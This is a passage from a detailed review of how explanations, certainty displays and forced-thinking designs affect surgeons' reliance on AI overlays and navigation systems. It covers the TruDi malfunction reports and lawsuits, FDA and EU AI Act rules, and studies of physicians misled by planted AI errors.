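The trial began in September 2025, with a planned end date of 30 July 2026. The registry entry lists it as recruiting and gives no results. Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to 15 August 2026 and found no trial that had randomised gallbladder operations to AI or no AI and measured clinical outcomes.

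Even when results come, the trial can detect only a very large effect. Operations by the same surgeon resemble each other, so five of them carry less information than one each by five surgeons. The loss is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of operations per surgeon and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between surgeons. If *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and 25 operations per group count as about 14. With 80% power, the trial would then detect a rise in the share of full critical views from 50% to roughly 95%, but would often miss a rise to 75%.

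A positive result could also have several causes. The text might help because the model's assessments are informative, or because any reminder of the three criteria makes surgeons finish the dissection, which a printed card could also do. Because the AI group gets both models, the result won't show whether the coloured zones or the named criteria made the difference.

### The average benefit

Clinicians read surgical video better with AI across many kinds of procedure. *Comparing artificial intelligence and healthcare professional performance in surgical and interventional video*, a 2026 meta-analysis, identified 146 studies and could pool 76. With AI help, clinicians' sensitivity was 1.18 times as high as without it (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.25), and their specificity was 1.05 times as high (1.02 to 1.08). On these averages, a clinician who finds 60 of 100 abnormalities and correctly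 clears 85 of 100 normal scenes without AI would find about 71 and clear about 89 with it.

Because sensitivity and specificity both rose, the AI did more than make people more likely to flag a problem. But a clinician could get both gains by copying an AI that is better than they are. Experts with AI help performed about as well as the AI alone, with ratios of 0.99 for sensitivity and 1.03 for specificity, neither significantly different from 1. These averages are consistent with experts mostly following the AI, but also with experts rejecting some of its mistakes and adding a similar number of their own. Most of the studies that the researchers found had compared AI with clinicians instead of testing it as an assistant.

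### A design that would isolate the explanation

None of these studies shows what effect an explanation has during an operation. The London simulator trial and the Toronto trial compare a complete system with no system. EUREKA offers no explanation, and the first patients had no comparison group. The randomised trial of certainty labels did vary the explanation, but its participants drew outlines on recorded clips without using surgical instruments.

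Researchers could run the missing experiment on the London simulator. Every surgeon would see the same AI outline, with the same planted errors, but the display around it would vary. One group would see the outline alone, another would also see a certainty map, and a third would see the map with its colours shuffled, which would be equally conspicuous but carry no information. If surgeons drilled into a badly outlined artery less often with the real map than with the shuffled one, the information must have helped. If both maps had the same effect compared with the outline alone, the benefit or harm came from having something colourful on the screen.

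To measure reliance, the researchers would record where each surgeon drilled relative to the true artery and whether they used a Doppler probe first. Pedal records would show when the surgeon looked at the AI's output. The experiment should also include one unexpected hazard away from the outline, in the first operation only, because surgeons would know to look for one after that.

The main obstacle is sample size. As in a follow-up to the certainty-label trial, each display would need about 80 encounters with a bad outline. With 19 surgeons, each would have to see four or five bad outlines per display, which could make them unusually wary. Recruiting surgeons from several hospitals would let each one see fewer bad outlines.

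A robot console would suit the experiment well because software can log every hand movement and a camera can track the surgeon's eyes, which stay in one place. In real operations, a hospital that already uses an overlay could randomly assign each operation to show it with or without the certainty map. Experts could then review the recordings, find the stretches where the outline itself was wrong, and compare what the surgeons did there with and without the map.

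## Reports of wrong instrument positions from the TruDi navigation system

In February 2026, Reuters reported a steep rise in complaints about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, after its maker added machine learning. The surgeon holds the instruments, and TruDi shows where their tips are. TruDi is not a robot, but the position it displays still counts as a suggestion.

### How the system locates an instrument

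The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the bones of the face and skull. In places, only thin bone separates them from the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries. The surgeon works through the nostrils with an endoscope. A CT scan taken before the operation shows what lies behind the bone, which the surgeon can't see through the endoscope.

To mark an instrument on that scan, the software has to track it. The FDA's 2020 clearance summary describes a pad that generates a magnetic field around the patient's head. The field induces a current in a sensor in the instrument's tip, and the software uses the current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second. A second sensor, on a forehead patch, lets the software account for head movements.

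The software also matches positions in the room to positions on the scan, a step called registration. The surgeon or a trainee traces the patient's face with a probe, and the software fits the traced points to the face on the scan. A marker on the scan then shows where the instrument's tip is. An error in tracking or registration puts the marker in the wrong place.

TruDi gained machine learning in September 2021, when Acclarent (2021), the Johnson & Johnson company that then sold it, announced two new features. TruSeg outlines structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument gets close to one. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone.

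As Acclarent describes them, both features analyse the scan, and neither works out the instrument's position. But both depend on that position. If the marker is three millimetres off, the alert for the eye may come too late even if TruSeg has outlined the eye perfectly. A certainty score for the outline would rightly be high, but it would not show the surgeon that the marker was off.

### What Reuters reported

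According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in TruDi's first three years or so on the market. After Acclarent added AI, the agency received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly happened because TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull.

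Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough had hers in May 2023. In both operations, the surgeon was using a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Both women allege that a carotid artery was damaged and that TruDi's AI contributed. One of them says in her suit that the product was "arguably safer" before the AI was added. The same surgeon performed both operations, which makes it harder to separate any effect of TruDi from other factors they shared.

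Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent aimed for "only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". The quoted phrase doesn't specify what the 80% measured, and the new technology outlined anatomy and planned routes. So even if the allegation is true, it doesn't mean that the marker was wrong one time in five.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Reuters could not independently verify the lawsuits' claims.

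### Why the reports cannot give an error rate

The number of reports depends on more than how often the system fails:

reports = operations × errors per operation × share of errors that someone reports

The count rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly average. If the yearly number of operations using TruDi tripled, and the share of errors that people reported also tripled, the yearly count would rise ninefold with no change in errors per operation. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations for either period, and the share of errors that people report is unknown. That share could be very low, which would make the true number of errors much higher than the count.

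The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, that several may describe one incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the FDA considered whether instruments from other companies had contributed to problems with a different navigation device. The agency had 196 reports about that device, including two deaths, but they contained too little information to tell.

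Surgical navigation systems also showed wrong positions before TruDi used AI. The FDA's *Navigational Accuracy Errors Associated with Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017), a safety notice from before TruDi went on sale, links errors in these systems to deaths and serious injuries. It lists possible causes including software faults, damaged hardware, poor registration, movement of the patient tracker and tissue shifting during the operation.

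One fault in TruDi is much better documented than the injuries. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), Acclarent told customers in September 2023 to stop using a particular curette (a scraping instrument) with software version 2.3.1 until they had installed an update. The display showed the curette's tip in the wrong place, which could lead to a leak of cerebrospinal fluid or damage to the skull base. The recall covered 141 units.

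The FDA lists the cause as a software design change and does not mention AI. TruDi's software misplaced the marker with at least one instrument, but the recall is not evidence that machine learning was at fault. It also does not explain the two strokes, because those lawsuits concern balloon procedures.

### Did the display show how accurate the position was?

A surgeon could judge the marker better with some indication of how far off it might be. Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2022) gives the accuracy as within two millimetres and describes on-screen warnings for interference from metal. Weak interference turns the green crosshairs yellow. If the metal is inside the main working area, the instrument disappears from the scan. The 2020 edition, which predates the AI features, gives the same accuracy and warnings.

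Crosshairs that turn yellow are an explanation in the broad sense. But as described, the color changes in response to interference, so the crosshairs could stay green after a poor registration or if the forehead patch had slipped.

The 2020 clearance summary, the FDA's 2023 summary for the next version, and the manual's account of location accuracy don't mention an on-screen estimate of error. The registration screen may still have shown surgeons a figure for how well the traced points fitted the scan.

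Individual errors can exceed the two-millimetre figure because the FDA's summary gives it as a root mean square, the square root of the average squared error. If nine positions are off by 1 millimetre and the tenth is off by 5, the result is √(34 ÷ 10), or about 1.8 millimetres, which meets the specification.

The tests for the 2023 version involved no patients. The error averaged 0.55 millimetres for magnetic tracking alone and 1.2 millimetres for the whole process in simulated use, including registration. Allen, Talmadge and Citardi (2024), in *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, measured TruDi's error in 20 real operations from late 2022. Across 98 positions, it averaged 0.93 millimetres and never exceeded 3 millimetres. The average was 0.81 millimetres when a fully trained surgeon had done the registration and 1.5 millimetres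 when a trainee had.

These results suggest that the system is usually accurate, but they don't rule out rare failures. A bad registration can affect every position in a patient, so the effective sample size for detecting such failures is closer to 20 than to 98. Even if none of 20 patients had an error above 3 millimetres, such errors could still occur in up to 14% of patients, at 95% confidence. Citardi acknowledged in UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) that some surgeons report errors of more than 3 millimetres.

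The study was not fully independent of the manufacturer. Engineers at Biosense Webster, which makes TruDi, supplied data from the system's logs, and Hearing Review quoted Citardi praising TruDi when it launched. To measure the error, the researchers needed log-reading software that hospitals can't buy, which suggests that surgeons could not read the error off the screen.

Some other systems display a margin. On the Nav1 Pico from Storz, a red circle at the tip of the probe shows the registration tolerance, and the probe turns orange if the registration is not accurate enough. This is closer to a certainty display, but a good fit between the traced points and the scan doesn't guarantee a small error deep in the head. *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration* distinguishes the accuracy a system predicts for itself from the distance between a target's true and measured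 positions, which is more clinically relevant.

The two can differ because of a lever effect, which *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* describes for navigation in children's cancer surgery. If registration leaves the scan slightly rotated relative to the patient, the error grows with distance from the point around which it is rotated:

error ≈ distance × angle in radians

A rotation error of 2° (0.035 radians) shifts a point 20 millimetres away by 0.7 millimetres and a point 80 millimetres away by 2.8 millimetres. The scan could therefore fit the face well while the marker near a carotid artery was off by almost 3 millimetres.

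### Touching a known landmark

Surgeons can test the marker without relying on the system's own accuracy estimate. In a 2017 notice, the FDA advised them to place the instrument's tip on an identifiable landmark, compare its real position with the displayed one, and repeat this throughout the operation. If the endoscope shows the tip against the back wall of a sinus but the marker is in the middle of the sinus, something is wrong. In its manual, Acclarent also instructs surgeons to verify instrument positions throughout the procedure.

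This is verification in Fok and Weld's sense. It is quick and requires no knowledge of the software, but a reassuring result can be wrong for several reasons.

A corner where two or three walls meet is a better landmark for checking accuracy than a flat wall, because it reveals errors in more directions. If the tip rests on a flat wall and the marker is off by three millimetres along that wall, the marker still appears to touch bone and the surgeon sees nothing wrong. Allen and colleagues preferred corners for their measurements. Because of the lever effect, though, even a check at a corner near the front of the nose may reveal little about accuracy further back.

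How well a surgeon can judge the displayed position also depends on the instrument. TruDi tracks the centre of the tip, so when the side of its 3.4-millimetre-wide suction tube touches a wall, a correct marker should appear 1.7 millimetres from the wall. A surgeon who expects the marker to touch the wall could mistake this accurate position for an error. The curette recall shows a more dangerous possibility, because a surgeon could have found the system accurate with the probe and then switched to the curette, whose tip the software displayed in the wrong place.

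Even after a surgeon has checked the marker, every position may be wrong if the forehead patch then shifts on the skin, and the FDA cautions that navigation systems can't immediately detect such movement. Surgeons can also compare the marker only with anatomy they recognise, which is hardest when they need the marker most. Disease or an earlier operation may have removed the usual landmarks, and a wire or balloon inside a sinus may be out of the endoscope's view. If surgeons suspect an error, the FDA advises them to confirm the position with a new scan during the operation or to continue without navigation.

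### Did surgeons over-rely on the marker?

The published reports establish neither that the marker was wrong at the moment of injury nor that the surgeon acted on it. Investigators would have to show both to establish over-reliance.

Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", according to Reuters. If so, the surgeon may have trusted a wrong marker, but he could also have been looking at the endoscope's picture while a correct marker showed the instrument near the artery. A court order keeps the records confidential.

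It is also uncertain whether an explanation would have helped. A marker on a detailed scan looks precise, and if its margin of error isn't shown, the surgeon has little but the anatomy to check it against. If a circle around the marker had shown a realistic margin of error and overlapped the artery, the surgeon would have had a good reason to stop. But a circle based only on how well the face fitted the scan might have been too small to reach the artery, and could have made a wrong position more convincing. An explanation of TruSeg's outlines would not have revealed a tracking error.

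TruDi's logs could help answer these questions, because they record all activity on the system during an operation. Allen and colleagues used them to reconstruct where the marker had been. Comparing a log with the endoscope video and a scan taken after the injury might show how far the marker was from the real tip, and whether the surgeon had first tested the marker on a landmark.

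## What regulators and surgeons' societies expect of explanations

Regulators in the United States and the European Union recognise automation bias as a hazard of AI that advises people. Both rely partly on users to catch the software's mistakes and expect information about its output to help them do so. But neither sets a minimum for how many wrong suggestions a surgeon must be able to catch.

### The US test

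In the US, whether a clinician can check a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. Congress created this test in December 2016. The statute, which the US government publishes on govinfo, excludes some software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system of sensors.
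2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that outlines an artery on live surgical video fails the first criterion. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), medical images include any image acquired for a medical purpose, and software that identifies normal or abnormal structures in one is analysing it. The FDA therefore regulates such an overlay as a device, however good its explanation is. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), is non-binding.

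The guidance has no example of an overlay on surgical video, but it describes similar software that reconstructs a patient's airways from a CT scan to help doctors place catheters and position markers that guide surgery. The FDA considers this software a device partly because it analyses an image and partly because it gives "a specific treatment directive".

The fourth criterion is only a condition for avoiding device regulation, so it doesn't oblige the maker of a regulated overlay to show surgeons the basis of each outline. The FDA can still examine the display when it reviews the device. But it cleared HYDROS, the prostate robot, even though the public summary of the AI planning feature mentions no certainty score or reasons.

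Some software used before a robotic operation might not be regulated as a medical device, such as a program that compares a patient's records and the radiologist's written report with guidelines, then lists treatment options a week before surgery. If the program analysed the scan itself, it would be a device.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted data. The guidance describes a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, it fails the criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it considered or which variables most influenced its advice.

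Most of this information is the same for every patient, so only the facts about the individual patient can help a surgeon spot when the software is wrong. The FDA also advises developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the user, and says developers may "in some cases" need to do usability testing.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA associates automation bias with errors of both commission and omission. The agency considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, when users lack time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" cannot meet the fourth criterion.

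Two examples in the guidance show how much timing matters. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use it to plan before the operation. But it would regulate software that predicts death during an operation from near real-time measurements and guides an immediate response.

According to the National Law Review, the FDA's January revision removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion, which concerns whether the software advises clinicians or directs them. The agency now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion, which concerns whether clinicians can check the advice, though several of its examples still cite both criteria.

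The FDA has thus accepted that making the basis for a recommendation available may not be enough when time is short. Congress made a similar distinction in the statute, which lets the FDA regulate otherwise exempt software if using it is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. In deciding this, the FDA must consider whether the professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis. However, both provisions determine which software the FDA regulates, and neither requires the maker of a surgical overlay to give the surgeon that opportunity.

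### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of high-risk systems. AI can be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent safety assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that its "deployer" can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the person or organisation using the system under its own authority, which in surgery will usually be the hospital. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain or interpret its output. The article doesn't necessarily require a heat map or certainty score on the surgeon's screen, so a hospital could receive much of this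 information in a manual that the surgeon never opens during an operation.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the maker must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely.

The article mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, such as AI overlays. But a surgeon who knows about automation bias can still be unable to tell which outline is wrong, and planted errors misled even physicians who had trained in AI.

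Article 14 also sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors. A maker might argue that a warning in the manual and an off switch are enough, while a regulator might want tests with deliberately wrong outlines. Technical standards could settle such questions. But according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

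### When the EU duties will apply

The two articles will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them by a year, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

Many surgical systems may not have to comply even then. The duties will apply to a system already on the market before the deadline only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company that launches an overlay in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it without meeting Articles 13 and 14, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and this could include systems for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities.

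The European Commission can also limit both articles where medical device law already provides equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply, and they must not reduce the overall level of protection.

The amendment also clarified what counts as a safety component. AI intended solely to assist the user does not have a safety function, and a maker might describe an overlay that way. That description probably wouldn't exempt an outline drawn beside an artery, because a component also counts if its failure endangers someone's health. Software that is itself a medical device doesn't need to be a safety component to be covered.

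A larger change could come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend medical device law and the AI Act's list of product laws. Medical devices are now in Section A of that list. Most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14, does not apply directly to products in Section B, where the 2026 amendment moved machinery. If legislators also moved medical devices to Section B, any duty to make surgical AI interpretable would have to come from medical device law.

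### The SAGES white paper

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) published a white paper on AI in June 2026. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that automation bias can make surgeons give up their own expert judgement, and that it is particularly dangerous when the AI's output is plausible but wrong.

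They also warn of confirmation bias, in which a surgeon notices the AI's output when it supports an existing belief and discounts it when it doesn't. In their example, a surgeon who has misjudged the anatomy dismisses the AI's correct finding and cuts the common bile duct. An explanation could make either bias worse, because a surgeon may accept weak reasons for a wrong outline they agree with, or find fault with good reasons for a correct outline they disagree with.

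Hashimoto and colleagues write that surgical AI is designed on the assumption that surgeons will oversee it critically, and that these biases can defeat that oversight. They still regard the surgeon as the final decision-maker. Makers and hospitals may share liability, although there are few precedents.

| | Possible grounds for liability | What the white paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Defective design, inadequate testing, failure to warn of known limits | Manuals, training and safety guidance; safeguards against use on the wrong kind of patient |
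| Hospital | Poor vetting, missed updates, keeping a system that performs badly | A review committee, regular audits, plans for responding to incidents, and a senior officer responsible for clinical AI |
| Surgeon | Following advice that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong | Training, possibly with certification, in the system's limits; telling patients what the AI does |

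Hospitals would also monitor how staff use AI from day to day, much as clinical pharmacists monitor the use of drugs. Surgeons' training would cover the AI's known failures and when to override its output. Hashimoto and colleagues think such training matters more than repeated practice when surgeons can't fully examine a model's reasoning.

These are sensible measures, but the recommendations do not include having makers or hospitals measure how often surgeons catch a wrong suggestion. An audit of the AI's accuracy would not show this. If surgeons accepted twice as many wrong outlines after a redesign of the display, the audit result would be the same as long as the model's outlines remained 95% accurate.

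Rejecting the AI's advice may not protect a surgeon from blame. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged cases of clinical AI use. When the AI advised departing from standard care and the patient was harmed, respondents were no less likely to hold clinicians liable if they had rejected the advice than if they had followed it. The survey measured public opinion, so courts may decide differently. But a surgeon who expects blame for overriding the AI has a reason to follow it regardless of its accuracy.

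### Can a surgeon review the basis?

The fourth US criterion and Article 13 both rest on the idea that people can review a recommendation once they have the right information. To catch a wrong outline this way, a surgeon must look at the explanation, have time to check it, and find evidence of the mistake:

chance of catching the error = chance of looking × chance of having time × chance that the check exposes the error

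Each chance assumes that the previous step succeeded. With hypothetical chances of 80%, 60% and 50%, the surgeon would catch 24% of wrong outlines through the explanation. Requiring makers to provide the basis makes these steps possible but doesn't ensure that any of the chances is high.

During an operation, a surgeon can usually pause to review a suggestion before a planned step, but not when an artery is bleeding. Regulators classify software by its intended use, but one overlay may be used in both situations. Its maker could show that surgeons have time to review its suggestions before a planned step without showing whether they do in an emergency.

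The surgeon also needs spare mental capacity to check a suggestion, and AI guidance raised workload in the London simulator trial. Even a surgeon with time to check can't spot a wrong outline from an explanation that would look the same beside a correct one, as a heat map often would.

### Does an explanation shift the blame?

An explanation could make it easier to blame the surgeon for an error without helping the surgeon catch it. Suppose a certainty map colours the inner edge of the carotid outline yellow two seconds before the drill reaches the artery. In court, a lawyer can freeze the recording and point to the warning, and an expert witness can study it at length. A mistake that was hard to see during the operation may then seem like one that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised. The maker can also argue that its system gave a warning.

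This incentive could also lead a company worried about lawsuits to design its system to display every doubtful region, because each omission could count as a failure to warn. The company's legal position would improve, but surgeons would see so many warnings that they might stop looking at them.

Hiding the basis for an AI's suggestion doesn't relieve the surgeon of responsibility. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, and that judges expect them to verify critical information independently. A surgeon without the certainty map would have the same duty to the patient but one fewer sign that something was wrong. The same applies to a navigation marker, such as TruDi's, if the display shows no margin of error.

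The reply is convincing about the patient's safety but less so about the surgeon's liability. If nothing on the screen or in the anatomy indicated an error, a reasonably prudent surgeon might have made the same mistake, which would help the defence. An unexplained recommendation could therefore protect a surgeon legally while leaving the patient in more danger. That protection would be unreliable, though. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that patients could challenge their consent to a treatment based on an AI recommendation that nobody could explain to them.

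A reassuring explanation might instead shift legal blame towards the maker. If the display had labelled the misplaced edge "98% certain", the surgeon could argue that the maker had encouraged the mistake. Such a label would be worse for the patient than no label, even if it later helped to establish who was at fault.

Responsibility also becomes less clear when several people can see the AI's output. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* raises the possibility that shared AI information could dilute the surgeon's authority and confuse the team about who is in charge. For example, a nurse might see a low certainty score on a second screen while the surgeon watches the instruments. If the hospital expects the nurse to watch for such warnings and speak up, it has to assign that job before the operation.

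Whether it is fair to blame the surgeon depends largely on whether they could have used the explanation in time. A court would need to know when the warning appeared, how long it stayed visible and what the surgeon was doing. It would also help to know how often other surgeons had caught the same kind of error with the same display. The maker is usually best placed to test this before selling the system.

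## Getting the surgeon to judge before seeing the suggestion

Developers can change when a suggestion appears, or whether it appears at all, instead of adding an explanation to it. The aim is for surgeons to form their own view of the anatomy first, so that they can compare the AI's output with it.

### Four changes to the display

The strictest design requires the surgeon to give their own judgement before seeing the AI's. For example, the surgeon points to where they think the edge of a carotid artery runs before the software outlines it. If the AI's edge is two millimetres away, the surgeon sees the difference, whereas someone who had the outline from the start might never have formed a different view. Pointing takes perhaps five seconds and tracing a whole edge perhaps 20, during which the surgeon gets no help from the AI.

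The overlay can stay hidden until the surgeon turns it on with a pedal, as in the first pituitary operations to use one. Each use takes about a second, and the view is clear between uses. This suits surgeons who know they are unsure. But surgeons who cut the wrong bile duct are usually confident they have found the right one, so they would have little reason to press the pedal.

The software can also withhold its output when the model's confidence is low. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, want systems to detect images outside their competence and to avoid "an authoritative-looking recommendation when uncertainty is high". Withholding output takes none of the surgeon's time, but it also hides some correct suggestions.

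Withholding uncertain outlines can lead surgeons to accept more wrong ones if the model's uncertainty poorly predicts its mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 outlines are wrong and surgeons accept four of those ten. The software then hides the 20 least certain outlines. Surgeons find the rest more reliable, check less, and accept 70% of the wrong ones they see. If the software hides seven of the ten wrong outlines, surgeons accept about two of the remaining three. If it hides only three, they accept about five of the remaining seven, compared with four when nothing was hidden. Surgeons can also mistake a blank screen for an all-clear, so the display should state that it is withholding an outline.

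The fourth option is to ask the surgeon to make a specific check, such as "count the structures entering the gallbladder", which might take five to 30 seconds. Unlike "Are you sure?", this prompts the surgeon to look at the tissue again, but it helps only if the check would give a different result when the suggestion is wrong.

### Early experiments on forced thinking

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential early study, tested them on a nutrition task rather than surgery. It analysed results from 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

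In some rounds, people saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. In others, they had to choose before seeing it, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed the AI | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
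| All questions: chose the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forced thinking raised *r*, the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected, from 36% to 52%. But in about half of those rejections, people chose another wrong answer, and people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

Accuracy over all questions barely changed, despite the gain on wrong suggestions. The published averages imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, scoring about 67% instead of 72%. That trade might be worthwhile when operating near an artery, though it would be a poor one for choosing ingredients.

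The benefit also depended on the person. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding thinking. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy it more and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The people who gained most also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary display.

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) had 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnose 12 chest X-rays. For some X-rays, the AI's diagnosis came with four images that other physicians had confirmed as examples of it, so that the doctor could check the diagnosis by comparing them with the patient's X-ray. The doctors could see the AI's diagnosis from the start, so they didn't have to make their own first.

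When the AI was right, physicians were correct 69% of the time with the examples, 64% with the diagnosis alone and 45% without AI. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 27% of the time with either display and 24% without AI, so the examples gave no detectable protection against wrong advice. The experiment could have missed a benefit, because each physician saw only about one wrong diagnosis per display and those X-rays were hard even without AI.

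The check may also have been too narrow, because all four examples were of the AI's diagnosis and none showed the alternatives. Fok and Weld's path to a single maze exit has the same limitation. Examples of both the cystic duct and the main bile duct would give a surgeon a fairer comparison.

Another drawback of making people commit first is that they get no support while they think. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) explored an alternative with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose a new airport in simulated emergencies. One version of the software recommended airports, while another gave only continuous hints during the flight, such as that a runway was wet. The hints helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. A surgical display could similarly warn of a dirty lens or a blocked view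 before it names any structure.

### Doctors who commit first can still give up a right answer

Pesapane's mammography experiment is the most direct medical test of whether judging first helps. Radiologists followed almost as many wrong suggestions when they judged the image first as when they saw the suggestion first, with or without heat maps. With 180 decisions in each condition, a benefit of ten percentage points could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of a large effect.

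*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) shows one reason why answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may not be enough. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its certainty, and could then change their minds. Afterwards they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one experiment, doctors recruited online, 20 per group, each diagnosed 30 written cases. In others, lay people answered science questions. None of the experiments involved surgery.

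When doctors' first answers differed from the AI's, their trust in the AI made a large difference to whether they accepted its diagnosis. When their trust was high, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then changed the display to counteract this. The AI's answer came with reasons to believe it when a person's trust was 4 or lower, and with one or two reasons it might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10. At high trust, these counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the experiment. They helped less when people saw them every time, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Doctors who saw the supporting reasons every time were less accurate than doctors who saw none.

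Over-reliance also fell when people with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their own final one. But the researchers tested this pause only on lay people.

Any of this would be hard to apply in surgery, because the system would need to measure the surgeon's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent record and people's responses, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings people gave. Asking surgeons for a rating every few minutes would take time. Surgeons also seldom find out straight away whether an outline was right, unlike the study's participants.

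### When doctors choose whether to look

A trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan gives little support to the idea that doctors, particularly those trained in AI, stay more critical when they consult it only by choice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

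| | Unaltered advice | Planted errors | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the loss in reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. If the loss came only from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT. Because consulting it was optional, the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done worse with advice they couldn't avoid.

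In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again let physicians choose whether to consult the AI, but added a warning for half of them. All 72 physicians had AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose answers again contained errors in three of six cases. The warned half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. Qazi and colleagues report that this group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

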